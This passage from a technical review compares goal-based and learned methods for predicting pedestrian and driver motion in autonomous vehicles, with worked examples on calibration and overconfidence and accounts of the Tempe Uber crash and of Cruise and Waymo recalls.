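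These results favour goal models when data are scarce or leave out an important reaction. But the test suited the goal-based robot, because the driver knew the robot's plan in advance and maximised exactly the kind of reward that the robot assumed. The researchers then created eight other drivers who broke these assumptions, including one who had blind spots, one who planned only a single step ahead, one who panicked and stopped when another car came close, and one who tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot still did better at first. The black-box robot caught up in most cases but did not overtake it, even with plenty of data.

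The goal-based robot's success was partly luck. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than he did. Its planner looked only a short way ahead, and with an accurate forecast it would have calculated that merging was not worthwhile over that period. The false forecast led it to merge, which earned more reward in the long run. On a real road, the same mistake would mean pulling out in front of someone who is not going to make enough room. Swamy and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions could interact badly with short-term planning in other settings. They expect black-box models to perform better eventually, given enough of the right data.

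They also trained both robots with the original driver, then tested them with the other drivers without retraining. The goal-based robot generally did better, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Several of the new drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier, and the goal-based robot kept merging as before. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and had to get him to move over. Most wrong predictions in that task still led to the right plan, so a better model of the driver would have made little difference.

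### New exits, new maps and noisy measurements

In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) compared a learned predictor with a goal-based one on recordings of real drivers. The learned predictor was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The goal-based predictor again used inverse reinforcement learning, with a reward covering speed, smoothness, distance from other cars and progress towards a short-term goal, such as a stop sign. Each predictor received ten time steps of a car's movement and forecast the next 30.

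In the first experiment, the researchers trained both predictors on 1,948 examples of cars leaving a roundabout by one exit, then tested them on all the exits. In the second, they trained on 39,764 examples covering every exit and tested on different maps. In the third, they trained on all the maps but added random errors to the measured positions during testing. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true positions.

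| What changed | Learned, familiar data | Goal-based, familiar data | Learned, after the change | Goal-based, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 m | 0.72 m | 2.96 m | 0.80 m |
| New maps | 0.37 m | 0.82 m | 1.69 m | 1.06 m |
| Noisy measurements | 0.36 m | 0.82 m | 7.09 m | 1.04 m |

The learned predictor did better than the goal-based one on familiar data, and its lead was larger in the second experiment, which had about 20 times as many training examples. The two experiments used different test scenes, so they give only rough evidence of the effect of extra data. Still, one would expect more data to widen the lead, because a network can keep learning details of behaviour from new recordings, while the goal-based predictor can only adjust the weights on a short list of things that drivers care about.

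After the changes, the learned predictor's error was between 4.6 and 20 times as large, while the goal-based predictor's error rose by between 11% and 29%. On the new exits, the learned predictor sometimes forecast that cars would turn sharply towards the exit it was trained on or drive through obstacles. The goal-based predictor's forecasts were less precise on ordinary driving but remained sensible.

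However, Sun and colleagues told both predictors which route each car would take, so neither had to work out a destination. The experiment therefore tested a model of driving preferences, such as how fast people like to go and how much space they leave. It provides little evidence about whether a car can tell that a woman at a bus stop wants to go to the pharmacy, because nobody can give the car her route in advance.

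Another difference is that the goal-based predictor had to follow the route, whereas the network could ignore it and sometimes did. Some of the network's large errors on new exits may therefore come from lacking this constraint rather than from lacking a model of what drivers want. A network that had to keep to the route would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not test one. The constraint was also a disadvantage for the goal-based predictor, because some recordings came with the wrong route and it followed that route anyway.

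The 7-metre error in the third experiment probably also exaggerates the problem, because the network had never seen noisy measurements and engineers can add noise to the training data. Sun and colleagues call both of their predictors very basic. They accept that better training would improve the network, but doubt that it would remove the problem of unfamiliar situations. They suggest using the network for common cases and switching to the goal-based predictor for unusual ones.

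### A straight line as a rival

Some of the networks' failures in new places can be fixed with something simpler than a model of goals. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compares neural networks with a rule that doesn't model goals and needs no training. The rule uses a pedestrian's last two positions to predict that the pedestrian will continue at the same speed in the same direction.

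The recordings showed 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. The researchers trained each network on four places and tested its forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds on the fifth. The straight-line rule had an average error of 0.39 metres, while the two best networks that made a single forecast had average errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres.

Nearly all of the straight-line rule's lead over the better of those networks came from one location outside a hotel. Most people there walked vertically in the image, while in the other four locations they mostly walked horizontally. The networks had learned the direction of the walkways without being given a map. At the hotel, a standard LSTM had an average error of 2.91 metres, compared with 0.27 metres for the straight-line rule.

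Schöller and colleagues then described each person's movement relative to their previous position and rotated the training paths at random, so that no direction was more common than another. This reduced a simple network's error at the hotel from 1.59 metres to 0.30 metres. Preparing the data better removed most of the error without any model of why people walk where they do. Wayformer also rotates each scene, which guards against the same mistake.

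Extra information about people improved the networks' predictions surprisingly little. The networks were as accurate with one recent movement as with the full history. They were no more accurate when their input included exactly where a pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours were about to walk. One reason may be that most people in these recordings kept walking, which leaves little for other information to explain.

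That is also why a low average error is a poor guide to safety. The straight-line rule predicts that the woman standing at the bus stop will keep standing there. This would be almost exactly right for most people at bus stops, so the rule's average error would be low even though it is completely wrong about the person who steps out. Schöller and colleagues showed how little the networks of 2019 gained from their complexity, but they did not test a goal-based predictor, so their results don't show how well one would have performed.

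### Smaller errors and safer driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more accurate trajectory predictors make a car drive better by putting eight of them into the same simulated car. They ranged from the straight-line rule to networks that used a map and the positions of nearby road users. In each experiment, the car made 50 short trips with each predictor among simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The driving score was an average of safety, speed and smoothness, with safety measured by the share of time the car spent within a metre of another road user.

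A predictor's error on recorded traffic did not reliably indicate how well the car drove. With the more sophisticated of two planners, the car tended to drive better with predictors that had larger errors. But when the researchers measured errors during the drives, smaller errors were associated with better driving.

The difference arises because recorded traffic cannot respond to the car. If a predictor predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the car keeps going, and she reacts to that. If it predicts that she will cross, the car slows, which may lead her to cross. Different predictors therefore lead to somewhat different situations, which the recording does not include.

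Computation speed also affected the driving scores. When the simulation ran in real time, the straight-line rule scored best, at 0.753, while a network called HiVT, which took about 24 times as long to make a forecast, scored 0.616. When Tran and colleagues allowed 30 times as long for computation, the straight-line rule scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. HiVT therefore did poorly in real time mostly because it was slow, and faster computers can reduce that problem. Inverse planning is also slow to compute, because the software has to plan a path for every candidate goal, but Tran and colleagues did not test a predictor of that kind.

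End-to-end systems show a similar mismatch. Researchers often score them with open-loop metrics, which measure the distance between the path a system plans and the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car, so other road users can react and small mistakes can build up. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven systems and found no significant relationship. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error but the second-worst closed-loop driving score. With only seven systems, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

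They also describe earlier research in which a simple network matched the best scores on a widely used dataset of recorded driving, although its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. Like the crossing predictors that relied on the driver's brake pedal, it relied on the car's motion, which reveals a great deal about what the human driver was about to do.

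Newer scores for recorded scenes measure whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. For eight systems, the ranking by one such score was close to the ranking in closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions alone. One reason for the lower figure for collisions is that the eight systems had very similar collision scores, between 97.8% and 99.5%.

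SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth of the eight systems in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also state that the scoring rules used for these results report slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear. A high driving score does not guarantee safety. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for a route, so a system that hits someone but finishes the route can still get half marks. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting collisions separately from distance errors, at every half-second for six seconds.

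### Newer predictors in unfamiliar scenes

Networks have improved since the experiments by Swamy, Schöller and Sun. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested four predictors built on the attention calculation described earlier, including Wayformer. They used about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset and, in each experiment, left one of three kinds of unusual scene out of the training data.

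The first kind of scene was crowded with road users who had no effect on the recording car. The researchers deleted them before testing, which ideally should not have changed the forecast. The second kind contained more potential conflicts with other road users, and the third had unfamiliar road layouts. The table shows how much larger the error at the end of the forecast was in the unusual scenes than in familiar ones, counting only the closest of six predicted paths.

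| Unusual scenes | Wayformer | MTR | SceneTransformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant road users deleted | 21% | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| More potential conflicts | 11% | 11% | 8% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | 8% | 8% | 17% | 37% |

When the researchers divided the scenes at random instead, the errors on new scenes were less than 1% larger on average. Unusual scenes therefore still increase the errors, but much less than new maps did in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the network's error was 4.6 times as large. The newer predictors' losses are closer to those of Sun's goal-based predictor.

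We can't tell whether the gap has narrowed, because Navarro and colleagues did not test a goal-based planner. The experiments also differ in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained their network on a single map in that experiment, while Navarro and colleagues used a far more varied dataset, and many of their unfamiliar layouts were simple straight roads. Counting only the closest of six paths also hides some mistakes. Modern learned predictors seem to fail less badly in new places than the old ones did, but it is unclear whether a goal-based predictor would do better still.

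MTR is the closest of the four to a model with destinations because it builds its forecasts around a set of likely end points. Its error grew by almost exactly as much as Wayformer's in all three kinds of scene, so the end points did not obviously limit the increase. This is weak evidence because the two networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers trained each model only once per test and ran MTR at less than half its original size. An end point is also only a place where a road user might be at the end of the forecast, and a person's goal may lie well beyond it.

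The results from scenes with more potential conflicts again show that distance errors can mislead. Wayformer's error grew by only 11%, but the share of scenes in which it predicted a path within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path rose by more than a quarter, from 5.2% to 6.6%. Even in ordinary scenes, Wayformer predicted such near-collisions more often (6.0% of the time) than a crude network that received no information about other road users (4.8%), although the crude network's final error was more than four times as large.

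How well a learned predictor performs in new settings seems to depend much on how varied its training data are. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, examined 24 datasets and found that predictors trained on one often fail on another. They also developed a measure of dataset similarity that was strongly related to how well predictors transferred between datasets. Engineers could use such a measure to check whether their recordings resemble conditions in a new city before a car enters it. These results support the learned-predictor view, although similarity between whole datasets is a poor guide to rare events, such as a child chasing a ball.

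The predictors in *ControlledShifts* are small, with between 1.5 million and 27 million parameters. Larger systems have made rapid progress in closed-loop tests. Wang and colleagues list results for 15 end-to-end systems on 220 short simulated routes, which researchers chose for their difficult interactions. UniAD, an older system, completed 16% of the routes without an infraction, and the best recent system completed 71%. The systems come from many research groups and differ in design and training data, so these results can't be used to determine how much any model of other people's goals contributed. Even the best system still failed on more than a quarter of the routes.

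More data and computing power may reduce such failures further. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes how driving models improve as they grow. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found that, within one family of models, failures in closed-loop driving fell predictably as prediction error fell. The pattern did not hold across different families, so it cannot be used to predict whether a goal-based design would beat a purely learned one of the same size.

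### A factory robot that plans around the worker

The best-known comparison outside driving involved real people. In Lasota and Shah's (2015) *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants shared a task with a robot arm. In one condition, the arm took the shortest path to its target. In the other, it planned its movements around what the person was going to do next.

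With the second robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster. The person and the robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle. They were also 15.1% farther apart on average, and participants said they felt safer and more comfortable. Both speed and distance could increase because the robot could work in one part of the space while the person was busy in another.

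This is good evidence that knowing a person's next task is useful, but weaker evidence about inferring it. The comparison robot ignored the person's next move. Lasota and Shah did not test a robot that forecast the path of the person's hand without any idea of the task, which might have kept out of the way equally well. Factory tasks also have few possible next steps, usually in a known order, whereas a pedestrian may be going anywhere.

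Greater distance between a person and a robot does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Lasota's thesis, *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration*, includes the same kind of experiment and also presents a separate safety system that continually calculates this distance. The system let people work safely very close to the robot without needing to know what they were going to do. Information about the person's next task made the work smoother, while the distance-based limit could protect the person if that information was wrong.

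### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet published a comparison of two versions of a current large driving model, one with a variable for pedestrians' goals and one without, both trained on the same recordings and tested in closed loop among people who react to the car. Swamy and colleagues came closest in design, but they used tiny models and a single simulated driver. Sun and colleagues used real recordings, but they supplied the route and did not use the predictions to control a car. The newer tests use better networks but leave out goal-based models.

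A useful experiment would repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of training data, to see whether the advantage of building in goals disappears. It would include streets unlike those in the recordings, and pedestrians whose goals are missing from the model's list. Both versions would need the same cameras, planner and motion limits. They would also need the same average speed, since either could avoid more collisions by driving more slowly.

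A test of whether a model of goals changes how often a system hits pedestrians would need to be large. Suppose one version hits a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 difficult encounters and the other in 1 of every 2,000. Researchers would need roughly 47,000 encounters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Tran and colleagues used 50 trips per predictor in each experiment, and the closed-loop test that Wang and colleagues examined has 220 routes.

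A simulator can supply that many encounters, but the choice of simulated pedestrians could favour one version. If they are programmed to pursue goals efficiently, the goal-based version has an advantage, as it did in the merging experiment. The learned version may have an advantage if the pedestrians are controlled by a network trained on recordings. Neither kind of pedestrian is sure to step into the road for the reasons real people do.

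## How wrong or overconfident inference leads to harm

A wrong guess about a pedestrian can harm someone only if the car acts on it, by keeping its speed or speeding up. In the earlier example of a car passing someone at the kerb, driving on was the right choice only if the chance of a crossing was below 1 in 1,000. The dangerous failures are therefore those that push the estimate below that figure when the true chance is well above it. They can start in the model of the person, the camera data or the training data, and several of them also affect machines that don't model goals.

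### Certain after one step

In the street-corner example, the walker wants either a shop along the pavement or a café across the road. With the rationality coefficient β at 1, the car must observe six or seven steps along the pavement before it can disregard the café. At β = 10, the first step multiplies the odds in favour of the shop by e^10.5, or about 36,000. The estimated chance that the walker wants the café falls to about 1 in 36,000, and the car drives on after that one step.

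If real walkers stray from the best path as often as β = 1 implies, 26% of those who want the café start with a step along the pavement, perhaps to get round a bin. If half of all walkers want the café, 26% of the people who take that first step are on their way there, so the model's estimate of that share is too low by a factor of more than 9,000. With the losses used earlier (1 for slowing down, 1,000 for driving on when the person crosses), driving on has an expected loss of about 260, but the car calculates 0.03.

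Engineers can set β too high even when they fit it to real data. People crossing an empty square have little reason to leave the direct path, so a β fitted to recordings of them will be too high for a pavement full of bins, puddles and dogs.

### A goal that nobody listed

Now β is 1 again, but the walker has a destination that isn't in the software's model. A friend has parked across the road, opposite a point 6 metres along the pavement. The walker takes six steps along the pavement and then turns to cross.

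After six steps, the model gives the shop a probability of 99.9% and the café about 1 in 1,300. It is most confident just as the walker turns towards the road. Steps along the pavement are far more likely if the walker is heading for the shop than for the café, so each one strengthens a belief that was wrong from the start.

By then, a car that set its speed by the goal alone would no longer allow for a crossing. A car that used the forecast of the next step would be safer at β = 1, because that forecast still allows for slips into the road, but it would lose this protection at β = 10.

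Fisac and colleagues describe the same problem for a drone flying near a person, who may head for a place the drone doesn't know about or walk around an obstacle it hasn't observed. In their example with an unobserved obstacle, a robot that kept its confidence in its model of human motion fixed came dangerously close to the person.

### Changes of mind and flickering estimates

A listed goal can also become the wrong one. Suppose β is 10 and the walker really does set off for the shop, but after three steps remembers a meeting in the café and turns into the road.

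| Where the walker is | Model's probability for the café |
|---|---|
| Three steps along the pavement | 1 in 670 trillion |
| 1 metre into the road | 1 in 15 billion |
| 2 metres into the road | 1 in 94,000 |
| 3 metres into the road | 81% |

For the first 2 metres, the car's sensors would show the walker in the road while the software still predicted that their next step would be parallel to the kerb. Baker and colleagues allow for changes of goal, which shortens this delay by giving recent movements more weight.

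Software that gives too much weight to the latest movement has the opposite fault, and its estimate flickers. Rasouli and Kotseruba found this flickering in estimates of pedestrians' intentions as well as in predictions of their actions. When they counted a model as wrong about any pedestrian for whom its answers were inconsistent, accuracy fell from 76% to 67% for SFGRU, the steadiest of four models, and from 72% to 55% for PedFormer. For a third model, BiPed, the largest jump in confidence between consecutive samples averaged 30 percentage points.

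If a car's estimate of a person's intentions fluctuates around the braking threshold, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 7 metres for each half-second that the estimate is on the wrong side. Engineers can make the car wait for several matching estimates before it brakes, but then each fluctuation restarts the wait.

### Thin evidence and misleading recordings

A model has less information about people who are in crowds or behind parked cars. *ESIA* (2026), which describes a system for predicting crossings, reports a failure in a crowded scene where other people hid the features that the system needed.

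A model's uncertainty estimates may not rise when evidence is missing. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that outputs two measures of its own uncertainty. In one example, parked cars hid a pedestrian's lower body, and the model estimated a 23% chance that the person intended to cross. Both uncertainty measures were almost the same as for a pedestrian in full view on a marked crosswalk. This is a single example, but a planner using those numbers would have had no indication that the evidence was limited.

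A model trained on recordings can misjudge people even when it sees them clearly. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the people at kerbs in the training data stepped into the road, and that standing still divides the odds of stepping out by ten. The model gives a motionless person about a 1 in 2,000 chance of stepping out, and the car drives on. Outside a school at the end of the day, where perhaps 1 in 20 people step out, the same stillness should give a chance of about 1 in 190, and the car should slow down. The model interprets the stillness correctly but starts from a base rate that is too low for that street. The shortcut described earlier, in which networks rely on a human driver's braking, can cause similar harm.

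### When a stated probability is wrong

A model is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

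ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the groups

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m* and *n* is the total.

Suppose a car slows down whenever the predicted chance that a person will cross is above 1 in 1,000. It meets 100,000 people whose true chance is 1 in 100, but its model predicts 1 in 2,000 for each. The car slows for none of them, and 1,000 step out instead of the predicted 50. The error is less than one percentage point, so the model could easily still have a good calibration score. If the model had instead predicted 10% for people whose true chance was 30%, the error would have been 20 points, yet the car would have slowed for all of them. Safety here depends on calibration near the threshold, which an average over all predictions barely measures.

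Some researchers do not measure calibration. *MTF-Net* (2026) evaluates "probabilistic confidence" with AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks people. Dividing every probability by 20, the error in the example above, would leave the AUC unchanged.

Published calibration errors are far too large for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) tested eleven kinds of network, averaging the predictions of three copies of each, trained on different data. Expected calibration error ranged from 2 to 24 percentage points, and the error in the worst group of predictions reached 44 points. Calibration also varied between networks with similar F1 scores. On the full set of JAAD pedestrians, two networks had F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50 but calibration errors of 9 and 22 points.

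Ashayer and colleagues report smaller errors on PSI, the dataset of near-conflicts that drivers labelled. For the answer the model chose, the error was 5.0 points on the first version of the dataset and 3.7 on the larger second version. Even 3.7 points is 37 times the threshold in the example. Some of the model's inputs also came from annotators' written descriptions of the scene, which a car would not have.

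Other scores from the same experiments are less reassuring. On the second version of PSI, when the model predicted that someone did not intend to cross, it was wrong 30% of the time. Its log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.75 before the researchers rescaled its probabilities. A program that said 50% every time would have scored 0.69. The model gave the right answer in 73% of cases, so it must have been very sure of some of its wrong ones. Rescaling brought the loss down to 0.56. (The paper also gives a calibration error of 36 points for the crossing probability itself on the first version of PSI. That figure cannot be right as it stands, because it would imply a mean squared error of at least 0.13, and the reported one is 0.093.)

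Estimates of drivers' intentions seem to have similar errors. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) found calibration errors below 10 points for its models before any correction, and below 6 for the better model.

### Overconfidence without a model of goals

Networks that forecast positions directly can be just as overconfident. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) examined networks that forecast each pedestrian's position as a two-dimensional bell curve. If the curve is right, 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions should fall within one, two and three standard deviations of its centre. For Social-LSTM, a well-known network, the figures were about 54%, 78% and 89%, averaged over four locations.

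The network was underconfident near the middle of its forecast and overconfident at the edges. About 11% of the true positions fell outside the largest region, which should have missed only 1%. A planner that relied on that region would have encountered positions outside it about ten times as often as predicted.

The researchers then retrained four networks to match the correct proportions and used the old and new versions to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. Across 16 pairs of networks and locations, the collision rate fell in ten, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was from 29% to 15%. Calibration improved in four of the five pairs where collisions rose, and worsened in the fifth. Better calibration seems to reduce collisions overall, but not in every case. Recorded pedestrians cannot step aside, which makes every collision rate look higher. Distribution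 shift also made calibration worse. When the researchers trained one network on three locations and tested it on the fourth, its average calibration error rose from 11 to 20 points.

A network can also leave out a possibility, much as a goal model does when a goal is missing from its list. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros et al., 2025) tested four networks on encounters in which two vehicles' paths crossed and one had to go first. The networks sometimes predicted only one order when both were still possible, and in some cases they predicted the wrong order just before the real one became inevitable. If the other driver gives way in all six forecasts a planner receives, the planner has no reason to prepare for a driver who doesn't.

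Relying on motion limits avoids errors about people's goals, but not errors in detection or classification. Software cannot compute a reachable set for someone it has not detected, and it has to know roughly what it has detected to choose a top speed for it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's final report describes, moment by moment, how the car's software classified her and where it expected her to go.

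The software assigned goals to objects by class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no explicit goal. The software could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions.

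| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
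| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For more than four seconds, every forecast placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane. Several of the failures described above occurred together. The system did not consider the right goal for her, it kept changing how it classified her, and each change erased the record of movement that would have shown where she was going.

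By the time the software detected the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h). Its designers had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which it needed about 27 metres to stop. It did not brake immediately, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

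Forecasting was one of several causes of the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. The investigators also blame Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company could have foreseen this pedestrian goal, which its system left out.

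Both sides of the argument about goals can cite this case. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, as a supporter of goal inference would advise. Uber also made it keep an object's past positions when its class changed, which helps any predictor. But the car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which reacts when a person enters the car's path, and Uber had switched it off to avoid radar interference. When the British organisation Thatcham Research reconstructed the crash with a standard car, that system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly. A simple reaction to movement would probably have protected the woman better than a model that assigned her the wrong goals.

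The crash also shows how a motion limit could fail. Treating an unidentified object as stationary gives it a reachable set of zero size. A cautious engineer would instead assume the object can move as fast as the fastest thing it might be.

### Recalls that name prediction

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise put the speed at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. According to Cruise's recall filing, quoted by InsideEVs, the rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear along, even though the visible rear was slowing down. The car therefore started braking too late. Cruise fixed the software two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2023), the US road safety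 regulator.

Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). The problem involved a towed vehicle that sat at an angle to its tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that its system "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

Both errors concerned how joined vehicles move, which has little to do with anyone's intentions, so a system with no intention model could make either of them. A motion limit might have prevented the Cruise crash. If the car had kept the safe following distance defined in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, measured from the part of the bus it could see, it should have had room to stop, whatever its software assumed about the front of the bus.

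Companies recall self-driving cars for several reasons besides faulty prediction. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 over their collision detection subsystem. In 2026, Waymo issued one recall because its cars might not stop for flooded lanes and another because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

### The child in Santa Monica

The Waymo that hit a nine-year-old girl in the Santa Monica crash described earlier could not interpret her behaviour until she came out from between two stopped vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, does not yet name a cause. In *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time with children about, which is a question about its speed before it detected her.

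The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, that takes about as much road as stopping completely from 16 mph. If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped just short of where it hit her.

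According to TechSpot, Waymo defends the car by comparing it with a model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation. That may well be a fair test of the car's braking, but it does not settle whether 17 mph was the right speed beside a line of vehicles dropping off children. The software could have judged that without estimating any individual child's intention.

### The cost of braking for nothing

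Engineers also have good reason to worry about overestimating the chance that a pedestrian will cross. Suppose, with invented figures, that one hard stop in 5,000 injures somebody in a car behind, and that a model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing for pedestrians whose actual chance is 1 in 20,000. A car that brakes hard for all of them will injure four people in the cars behind for every pedestrian who would have stepped out. Slowing gently would avoid most of those injuries, but only if the forecast comes early enough. A Waymo that stopped suddenly in Denver did set off a crash among the vehicles behind it.

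Moving cameras can produce such false alarms. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a pedestrian standing still at a corner while the car approached. The person grew larger in the image and seemed to drift against the kerb and buildings, so the model wrongly predicted a crossing. In a second case, it made the same error when someone stepped forward without intending to cross.

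Stopping can also obstruct other people. Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The power cut triggered those stops, not a misread pedestrian, but a car that stops whenever it is uncertain about a person would block roads in the same way, much like the robots that freeze in crowds.

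Attempts to reduce excess caution can bring back the danger that the caution was meant to prevent. Uber's one-second wait was one example, and a later Waymo recall is another. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the company designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A car waiting for a school bus could infer that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Even if the bus driver wanted the car to move, that would not show whether a child was about to walk round the front of the bus.

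## Ways to act safely on an uncertain inference

A car that ignored every estimate of what pedestrians want would have to crawl past anyone standing near its path. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to use these estimates without fully trusting them. Some methods predict a wider range of behavior when the forecast seems unreliable, and others limit what the car may do on the basis of the forecast. Their guarantees differ, and most depend on an assumption about people.

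### Confidence that falls after a surprise

A car that fixed the Boltzmann rule's rationality coefficient β at 10 could become almost certain of a walker's goal after one step. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the model explains the person, and their robot estimates it as the person moves. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each step the person takes, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely that step would have been at that value of β.

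Suppose the software has been given the correct goal for the walker at the street corner, which is to reach the shop, but initially assigns equal probabilities to β = 10 and β = 0.1. At β = 10 a step along the pavement is almost certain, and at β = 0.1 its probability is 53%. Three steps along the pavement raise the probability of β = 10 to 87%. The forecast still gives a 6% chance that the next step will be into the road, nearly all of it because β might be 0.1.

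If the walker then steps into the road, the probability of β = 10 drops to about 1 in 2,500, and the forecast chance of another step into the road rises to 47%. A model with β fixed at 10 would keep predicting steps along the pavement.

The same mechanism helps when the person's real goal is missing from the software's list. None of the listed goals explains the person's steps well, so low values of β gain probability and the forecast spreads out. But this happens only once the person's movements stop fitting the listed goals. Until turning into the road, the earlier walker heading for a friend's car would have looked like someone going to the shop, which would have raised the software's confidence.

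Fisac and colleagues use these forecasts to steer a small drone around a walking person. The drone rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any one moment, allowing for the furthest it could stray from its planned path. This keeps collisions unlikely if the forecast probabilities are right. The calculation also slightly underestimates the risk, because the chance of a collision over a whole path can be higher than the chance at its worst moment. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this, and they assume that the person does not react to the drone.

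The researchers recorded 16 people walking once in each of three situations, then replayed the 48 walks to a simulated drone. The table compares the drone that estimated β with one that fixed it at 0.05 and one that fixed it at 10.

| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The drone knew the person's goal | About the same | About the same |
| The person avoided a coffee spill unknown to the drone | Usually greater | Shorter |
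| The person walked to two known goals, then an unknown one | About the same | Several seconds shorter |

Estimating β improved safety only in the situation with the spill. In the situation with the unknown goal, which more closely resembles a pedestrian with an unexpected destination, the benefit was speed.

With the spill, even the drone with β fixed at 0.05, a setting that represents low confidence in its model, came closer to people than the one that estimated β. One possible reason is that a vague forecast assigns little probability to any particular place. The drone had to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person, in a room 3.66 metres across. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that the drone was inside that square would be only about 0.7%, before allowing for the drone's own position errors. That is below the 1% limit, so a drone with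 no information about where the person was could fly almost anywhere. A vaguer forecast makes a machine more careful only if the limit on risk is strict enough.

### A margin set by past errors

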